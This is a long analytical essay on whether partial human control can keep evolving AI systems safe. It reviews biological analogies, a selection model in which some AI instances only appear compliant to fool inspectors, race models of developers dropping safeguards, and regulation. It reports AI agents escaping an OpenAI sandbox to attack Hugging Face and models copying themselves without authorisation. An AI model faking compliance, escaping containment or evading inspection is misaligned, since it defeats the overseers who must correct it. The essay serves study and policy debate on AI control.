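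Partial control has both failed and succeeded in medicine. Malaria parasites evolved resistance to drugs, but health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because they only needed each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once, since a microbe that resists one drug seldom resists them all. If one copy in a million evades each of two independent checks, only one in a trillion evades both. But it is hard to guarantee that checks on AI agents are independent, as the breakout from OpenAI's sandbox showed.

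The resistance argument also requires survivors that can keep reproducing. A self-copying program outside its sandbox can do this, but a program in AlphaEvolve can't, because it depends on the control program to copy it. A flawed test can still favor programs that cheat, much as Avida's programs evolved to behave differently when tested. The control program would then make more copies of them, but the developer could delete the whole lineage.

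### Dogs, cats and chess programs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, had already compared AI with domesticated animals instead of microbes. They define domestication by who controls reproduction. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so competition among dogs has favoured meekness. They argue that AI is domesticated in the same sense because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They also allow for degrees of control. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

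Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this comparison gives false reassurance. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur colour, which have no effect on a farmer's ability to control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans have more of it. Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

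The chess example is weak because a chess program can only return moves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could write code and reach a network service, and OpenAI's training had reinforced their habit of testing limits. They didn't need a drive for dominance to break in. The incident fits Boudry and Friederich's warning that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, but it also supports the claim that selecting for ability can weaken control.

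Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers selecting against it. The objection works against a scheming agent but not against Avida's programs, which evolved to pass a test even though they had no motives to hide.

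The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that when so many people choose variants for so many purposes, the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and that breeders' differing tastes make AI less likely to evolve towards one selfish type. He is right that this selection isn't blind, but no one controls it centrally, because no one can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

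### The exchange in July

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter that PNAS published in July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the three researchers had overstated how near it was. For example, they had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to an ecosystem, although its human designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. The two sides differ partly in emphasis. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the April paper itself rates breeder scenarios as less likely to end in catastrophe.

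In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the phrase they quote requires measures to be cost-effective, so regulators would have to know what each safeguard costs and how much protection it provides.

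Their other main argument is that developers will have to judge complex systems by behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal, and that behaviour is unlikely to reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. Arithmetic supports this, since a system that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure (0.9999^1000). They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse, but they give no figures for it, and experiments show no consistent trade-off. Fixing Avida's mutation rate made populations much fitter, while freezing the crude first meta agent in Hyperagents prevented a large gain.

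On timing, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but an ecosystem scenario needs self-copying to begin.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits lost by avoiding a technology, and he blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He accepts that developers will judge AI by its behaviour but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is a fair reply about breeding in general, but it is less reassuring about rare failures, because one dangerous dog does less harm than one dangerous AI might.

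Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides agree on the rule that matters most for central copying. They disagree about what would happen if someone broke the ban. Boudry expects a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But his paper with Friederich uses most computer viruses as an example of copying without any source of mutation. Human hackers create most of the new variants, so decades of survivable malware are weak evidence about programs that could invent their own.

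Rana and Singh wanted to replace the argument over labels with rules that an auditor could check. They would examine whether a system can evolve and require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model merges and reward models. A developer could release a system only if the system can neither acquire cloud computing by itself nor deploy itself unsupervised. Each variant would also need a digital signature that the developer can revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

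These rules are clearer than a demand for complete control, but most of them prohibit certain outcomes without setting an acceptable level of leakage. In the example of the hidden programs, the outcome depended on how many surviving copies each program left and whether its offspring inherited the ability to hide. Lineage records could help measure this inheritance by showing whether the variants that evade a check are related.

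### When a penalty favours real compliance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how to calculate when partial control works. In their model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. An instance that devotes all its resources to replication leaves *m* offspring in each cycle of training and deployment. Serving humans reduces that number by a fraction *c*.

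Humans inspect the instances and penalise those they judge to be self-directed, for example by withholding computing power or limiting deployment. A penalised instance loses a fraction π of its offspring, so π = 1 stops it from reproducing. Inspectors misjudge self-directed and compliant instances at the same rate, ε. Each instance inherits one of four types of behaviour.

| Type | Behaviour | Offspring per cycle |
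|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts all its resources into replication | *m*[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | Really serves humans, at cost *c* | *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Stays self-directed but pays *c*_D to look compliant | *m*(1 − *c*_D) |
| Escape | Pays *c*_E to replicate outside human control | *m*(1 − *c*_E) |

The compliant type must outgrow the self-directed one, which requires

(1 − *c*)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π.

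Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives the lowest penalty that works:

π > *c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε).

The compliant type must also outgrow display and escape. If *c*\* is the smaller of *c*_D and *c*_E, this requires (1 − *c*)(1 − επ) > 1 − *c*\*, which sets an upper limit:

π < (*c*\* − *c*)/(ε(1 − *c*)).

In their example, Lo and Zhao set the costs at 10% for compliance, 15% for display and 20% for escape, with an error rate of 10%. These values give a lower limit of 0.1/0.81 ≈ 0.123 and an upper limit of 0.05/0.09 ≈ 0.556. The table shows each type's offspring as a percentage of *m* at three of the penalties they tried.

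| Type | Weak penalty (π = 0.1) | Moderate penalty (π = 0.3) | Severe penalty (π = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fastest-growing type | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A weak penalty reduces offspring by less than serving humans does, so selection favours self-direction. A severe one backfires because inspectors sometimes penalise honest instances by mistake. The compliant type loses 10% of its offspring by serving humans, and at a penalty of 0.9 these mistakes remove 9% of the rest, for a total loss of about 18%. Display, which means only looking compliant, reduces offspring by 15% and removes the risk of a penalty, so selection favours it over real compliance.

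Better inspection widens the range of useful penalties. With these costs and an error rate of 5%, any penalty from about 0.11 up to the maximum favours real compliance. At an error rate of 20%, the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28. No penalty works if the error rate is above about 27% or if faking costs less than complying.

The model therefore contradicts the strictest version of the claim that control must be complete. A penalty that removes only 30% of an instance's offspring, with one judgement in ten wrong, is enough to favour real compliance over all three alternatives. But this result concerns shares of the population, and for an escaped AI the absolute number matters more. If *m* is 1.5, the escape type multiplies by 1.2 each cycle, even though compliant instances multiply faster. After 20 cycles there would be about 38 times as many escaped instances as at the start, so Müller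 and colleagues' demand for near-perfect containment remains reasonable on this point.

Lo and Zhao also assume that display always fools the inspectors, which makes harsher penalties more likely to backfire. If inspectors caught fakes at least as often as they wrongly flagged honest instances, and faking cost more than complying, a harsher penalty would never favour display over compliance. A developer worried about backfiring penalties should therefore measure how often the test flags deliberate fakes as well as its overall error rate.

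Display would also spread slowly in this example. At a penalty of 0.9, the ratio of display to compliance grows by only 3.8% per cycle, so display would take about 124 cycles to go from 1% to an even split with compliance. That is 31 to 124 years with Lo and Zhao's cycles of three months to a year. A small advantage spreads much faster in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produces 80 new agents in about two weeks.

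### What happens when control ends

Penalties work only while humans enforce them. If humans stop and treat helpful and self-directed instances alike, helpfulness still lowers an instance's fitness but no longer brings an advantage. If it lowers fitness by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed instances falls by 5% in each normal cycle. Lo and Zhao calculate that after 50 cycles, about one human generation, the ratio has fallen to 7.7% of its starting value.

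A population that began 99% helpful would be about 88% helpful at that point, but only 37% after 100 cycles and 4% after 150. The decline is slow at first because there are few self-directed instances to multiply. A developer who removed a safeguard and saw little change for several years could wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary.

If selection under human control had already favored instances that only looked compliant, their behavior would change as soon as they had no reason to look that way. They would have been self-directed all along, so the change would require no further evolution.

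Lo and Zhao think benefits that depend on behaviour could replace penalties. For instance, after a failure that affects a whole lineage, humans could restore only the instances that had served them. If such failures occurred in 2% of cycles, restoration were perfectly accurate and the AI could not restore itself, selection would bring the share of helpful instances to *p*/*c* = 0.02/0.05, or 40%. That share would fall as AI systems became better at restoring themselves.

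Lo and Zhao derive the thresholds from assumed costs and error rates, and present them as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to train. It can show that moderate control might work and harsh control might backfire, but not which would happen with real AI.

### What a simple market selected

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on actual language models. Each population had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results.

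Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid one unit for each token they produced. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a copy of one of the five most profitable survivors, using a language model to rewrite the copy's prompt. A neutral version had no money and replaced two random agents per round. Each version ran ten times. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan around the incentives.

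| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At first, an average agent lost roughly 215 units per round in the first market and 209 in the second, so it went bankrupt in about five rounds in either. Under the token charge, agents that answered without showing their working lasted longer and left more copies. Their prompts came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

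Accuracy collapsed, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because the model needs tokens to work through a calculation. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, and they were closely linked in the neutral version too. Answers in the neutral version became longer and more accurate, though the changes were not statistically significant, so the token charge seems to have overcome a tendency in the opposite direction.

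This result supports part of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objection to the domestication argument, since selecting for one trait can change another that the breeder values. It doesn't show that incomplete control leads to evasion, because the researchers' program controlled copying completely, making every copy and removing every bankrupt agent. The harm came from what the market charged for. In Boudry's terms, the agents remained domesticated throughout.

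If nine answers in ten were wrong, many real customers would notice and stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where nobody checks the answers or nobody can. They suggest testing markets that charge for both mistakes and tokens, which would be closer to how companies buy AI services.

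## Whether competition would make developers drop the safeguards

Inspections like those in Lo and Zhao's model cost money, and a company that keeps a costly safeguard may lose customers or a development race to a competitor that doesn't. Competition could then lead developers to drop a safeguard even when they would all be better off if everyone kept it.

### How rivalry could loosen control

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI can meet these conditions without copying itself, because companies imitate products that sell and abandon those that don't, much as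 Microsoft rebuilt its web browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

In the future that Hendrycks imagines, staff check an AI's work carefully at first. After months with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI broader goals, access to bank accounts and authority over other AIs, and firms that don't do the same lose business. Competition also loosens the limits on the AI's conduct. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second usually does better and other companies adopt it. Once AI systems develop their own successors, humans lose influence over the next generation too.

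Hendrycks argues that at each step in the history of AI, competition led developers to give up some control in return for better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted.

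That history shows developers accepting less control for an enormous gain, since AlphaZero could master several games and Deep Blue only one. It is weaker evidence that they would drop a safeguard to gain a few per cent. AlphaZero's developers also kept control over selection. They gave up much of their understanding of how the program chose its moves, but their training program still determined which versions to keep. Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative and accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent it.

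### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a game. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, and *s* is the probability that this AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

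Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from competing. That level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the lead and *e* is the enmity, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the AI is safe only 20% of the time. Halving the enmity raises that to 40%.

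Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the average gap between the best two teams, which is μ/(*n* + 1) and so halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. More surprisingly, information also increases the danger in the model. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that is more than 1. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, the AI is then safe half the time, compared with a third of the time when everyone knows who is ahead. This is because a team that knows it is just behind can turn certain defeat into victory by cutting safety a little, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its odds.

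The teams in this model fully understand the danger, and they fear it because a team that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause a disaster. Real developers may underestimate the risk, which would lead them to spend less on safety than the model predicts. But few real races have a single winner, which may weaken the pressure to cut that spending.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should step in. In the simplest form of their model, two teams race for a large prize. A team that skips safety moves *r* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. If both teams are safe, each wins half the time. If both are reckless, each still wins half the time, but they finish *r* times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*. They do better by both being safe if

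*r*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, *p* > 1 − 1/*r*.

A reckless team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, while two teams of the same kind average half a prize each. Against one opponent of each kind, a reckless team wins 1½ prizes before setbacks and a safe team wins ½, a third as many. Safety therefore spreads under competition only if 3*r*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, *p* > 1 − 1/(3*r*).

Regulation helps between these two thresholds, where both teams would gain from safety but competition favours recklessness. Above the higher threshold, reckless teams lose out even without a rule. Below the lower one, the extra speed is worth the risk, and a rule would slow progress for little benefit. Han and colleagues even find that, under some conditions, society gains if regulators encourage risk-taking in a long race.

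### A nine-day delay

Suppose a safeguard lengthens a 180-day development cycle by 5%, or 9 days. A rival without it works 189/180 = 1.05 times as fast. In Han and colleagues' model, the thresholds are then about 5% and 68%. If skipping the safeguard carries a 10% chance of a ruinous setback, which is between the two, both developers would be better off keeping it, yet competition favours dropping it. The range is so wide because, in the model, whoever finishes first wins the whole prize, even if they finish only a day ahead.

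Armstrong and colleagues' model accounts for the size of the lead and gives a milder answer. If complete safety takes nine days, a leader with a totally hostile rival can take all nine if its lead is at least that long. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of four and a half days is enough. With total hostility and a lead of only three days, a third of the protection would remain.

The delay adds up over several cycles. The table assumes that the rival never adopts the safeguard and that the two developers are otherwise equally fast.

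| Lead at the start | After one cycle | Cycle in which the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Rival ahead by 4 days | 1st |
| 30 days | 21 days | 4th |
| 90 days | 81 days | 10th |
| 180 days | 171 days | 20th |

A developer with a 90-day lead could keep the safeguard for about five years before losing first place. That is a long time in AI, and the developer could drop the safeguard or find a version that takes less time well before then. A developer with a five-day lead would lose first place in the first cycle.

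However, most AI products don't compete for a single prize. If a model earns a steady income for 180 days until a successor replaces it, a nine-day delay costs about 5% of that income. A 10% chance of losing everything would be a larger expected loss, so a developer who only wanted profit would keep the safeguard. Nine days is also short by recent standards. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed would mean 36 extra days per 180-day cycle if computing were the only bottleneck.

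Competition would not push developers to drop a safeguard that improves results, because a developer who dropped it would fall behind. Fixing the mutation rate made Avida's populations much fitter on rugged problems, and removing the oldest networks instead of the worst gave Real and colleagues better image classifiers. Competition would spread such safeguards if developers knew they helped. An ablation showing the benefit could therefore persuade developers who would resist a rule requiring them.

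Safeguards whose benefits come late are an exception. In Avida, the best fixed mutation rate helped only in the long run, and programs that carried it soon lost to programs that never mutated. A company that has to show results every quarter could likewise abandon a safeguard before seeing its benefits.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. This is the nearest evidence from real companies, and it shows how a developer that had promised to put safety first reasoned about its rivals. The case did not involve evolutionary methods or any of the five safeguards.

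Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would require. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing models until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, keeps the protections already in use, which mainly guard against help with biological and chemical weapons and against theft of the models. It turns many of the stricter protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

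The policy mainly cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

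Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives further reasons. The company had expected clear thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, some of the strictest protections may be more than any single company can achieve alone. The research organisation RAND judges that its highest security standard for AI models can't currently be met, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

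Anthropic also says that the protections it kept came at reasonable cost. This fits the race models, in which developers keep cheap safeguards and drop expensive ones. But it is only one case, and the account of the costs is the company's own.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises from AI laboratories worthless. They see no reason for other developers to commit themselves if Anthropic won't.

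Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund share some of these concerns in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

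On balance, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger enormous costs, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The new policy requires Anthropic to report publicly every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer this honesty to a promise that the company would probably not have kept, although Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

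Anthropic had already weakened its promise once. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic relax its protections only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 version removed the pause commitment. Each step made Anthropic's conduct depend more on its competitors, which fits Hendrycks's argument better than one sudden reversal would.

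The remaining promise depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for the model's safety, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, choosing more safety when its lead is larger.

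Competition doesn't always prevent a pause. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training for weeks, though no rule required them to. They accepted the delay because their own systems had visibly failed, and a general promise might not have been enough to make them do so.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Anthropic's competitors also take rivals' actions into account in their policies. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A year later, OpenAI (2026) described the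 same framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google uses a similar comparison to decide whether a model that criminals or terrorists could misuse is safe to release. Google reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers apply the same level to similar models.

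Each decision can be reasonable by itself. If anyone can get the same dangerous advice from a rival's model, refusing to give it prevents little harm. But if three developers each judge that they add little to the risk from the other two, all three could relax their safeguards, although none would have wanted to be first. OpenAI's condition limits this, because two developers cannot each be more protective than the other. A single careless rival could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

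This reasoning is much weaker for control over selection. A second source of the same dangerous advice may change little, but an AI that escapes its sandbox is a new danger even if a rival's AI has already escaped. Google's framework partly reflects this. For models that can speed up AI research, it does not list rivals' protections among the reasons for releasing a model, though it still allows comparison with rivals when deciding on security against theft.

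### Letting a token market decide who reproduces

Some developers have given up control without a rival forcing them. In 2024, Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain computing project, developed Spore.fun, an experiment that *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes as a "hunger games for AI agents". Each agent has its own crypto-token, which people can buy and sell. Once the total value of an agent's tokens reaches 500,000, the agent may produce two children. The parent's token holders vote on the children's characteristics and purpose, and agents that do badly disappear.

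The agents post on social media, trade on a blockchain and run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which surveys groups of AI agents, explains that this hardware lets them operate with little direct human intervention. Unlike a sandbox, which protects the outside world from a program, this hardware protects the program from outsiders, including people who might want to stop it.

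The reason for giving up control was scientific curiosity as much as profit. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong, who studied the project in *Spore in the Wild* (2025), point out that closed simulations such as Tierra and Avida usually level off after an early burst of novelty. They suggest that agents living in an open environment, with money at stake, might keep producing new things. Thomas Ray had similar hopes for Network Tierra, and *Hyperagents* lists more editable selection as future work.

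Humans still took part in selection on Spore.fun. Token buyers determined which agents could reproduce, and voters shaped the offspring, but there was no longer a single experimenter who could decide for all the agents. Token value was also a poor score. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist, so an agent with a billion tokens reaches the threshold when one of them sells for 0.0005. A few enthusiastic buyers can push the price that high even if the agent has done nothing useful, so this kind of selection favours agents that attract attention.

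*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* shows only three generations of agents. If every agent had its two children, one founder would produce a family of seven, including itself. Three generations are too few to show much about evolution, let alone lasting novelty. The experiment did show that people will build such a system and put money into it.

It also had a forerunner with a more radical aim. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that copies itself on a blockchain. Its developers ran it in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no value, and planned to move it to the main Ethereum network. They wanted an artificial agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans".

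Some work from 2026 considers what happens when nobody is in charge. Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), as *Conversable Complexity* summarises it, argues that an agent's autonomy depends on the infrastructure it runs on as well as its model's ability. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that turn feral after the people they worked for die.

Race models assume that teams cut safety because they want to win, and would keep it if everyone else did. The models therefore miss the loss of control in projects like Tong's, which removed central control because its absence was the attraction. An agreement between the leading laboratories wouldn't affect such projects, although a law could. These projects are small at present, but they can use any capable model their owners can download or rent.

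### Outside pressure to keep control

Governments can change the outcome of a race by penalizing recklessness or by putting all competitors under the same rule. Anthropic explains that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These rules make it harder for a company to hide that it has dropped a safeguard it described publicly, but they leave companies much freedom to choose their own safeguards.

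California is also trying to punish a failure of control. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, Suzanne Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

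In its lawsuit, which has only begun, the state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. Rebecca Boone, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

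In the nine-day example, losing the profits would work like a setback. Suppose skipping the safeguard carries a 10% chance of an accident, and the state separately catches a reckless developer with probability *q* and takes all its gains. In the winner-takes-all race, safety spreads only if

3 × 1.05 × 0.9 × (1 − *q*) < 1, that is, *q* > 0.65.

To deter recklessness, courts would have to catch about two in three reckless developers. In a market that pays steadily, the risk of an accident would deter them by itself. Lawsuits are therefore most useful when the temptation to drop safeguards is moderate. They are unlikely to deter a company that believes the first powerful AI will decide everything, and they come only after the damage.

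A bill in the US Congress would act earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would ban such systems and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and reviews. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

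The bill would end the race within the United States while the pause lasted, because no developer could gain by continuing. It would not bind foreign developers, so Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem because people who break the law could go to prison. The bill has not passed, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

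Casar also wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Reason reports that he calls this a priority for the next Congress. This ban would apply much more directly to evolutionary AI development than the broader bill, but its effect would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve has sped up Gemini's training, and Hyperagents rewrite their own tools. A wide definition would ban both, including the safeguards research that uses them. A definition limited to AI that trains its own successor without human approval would allow them. A law could instead require frozen reproduction code or human approval of each new version. Developers would then keep the benefits of central copying.

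British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain plans to seek support for the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's major economies.

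These requirements fall well short of the "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry demand, but they could still weaken the pressure to race. Incident reports would show developers and regulators how often sandboxes fail, and independent checks could give each company some assurance that its rivals were taking the same precautions. Going by the race model, however, the checks could also encourage two companies to cut corners if they revealed that one was only days behind the other.

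The compact is still a proposal, and G20 agreements are not usually legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join, since both have developers that could carry on without it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home, so for now the plan does not bind British developers either.
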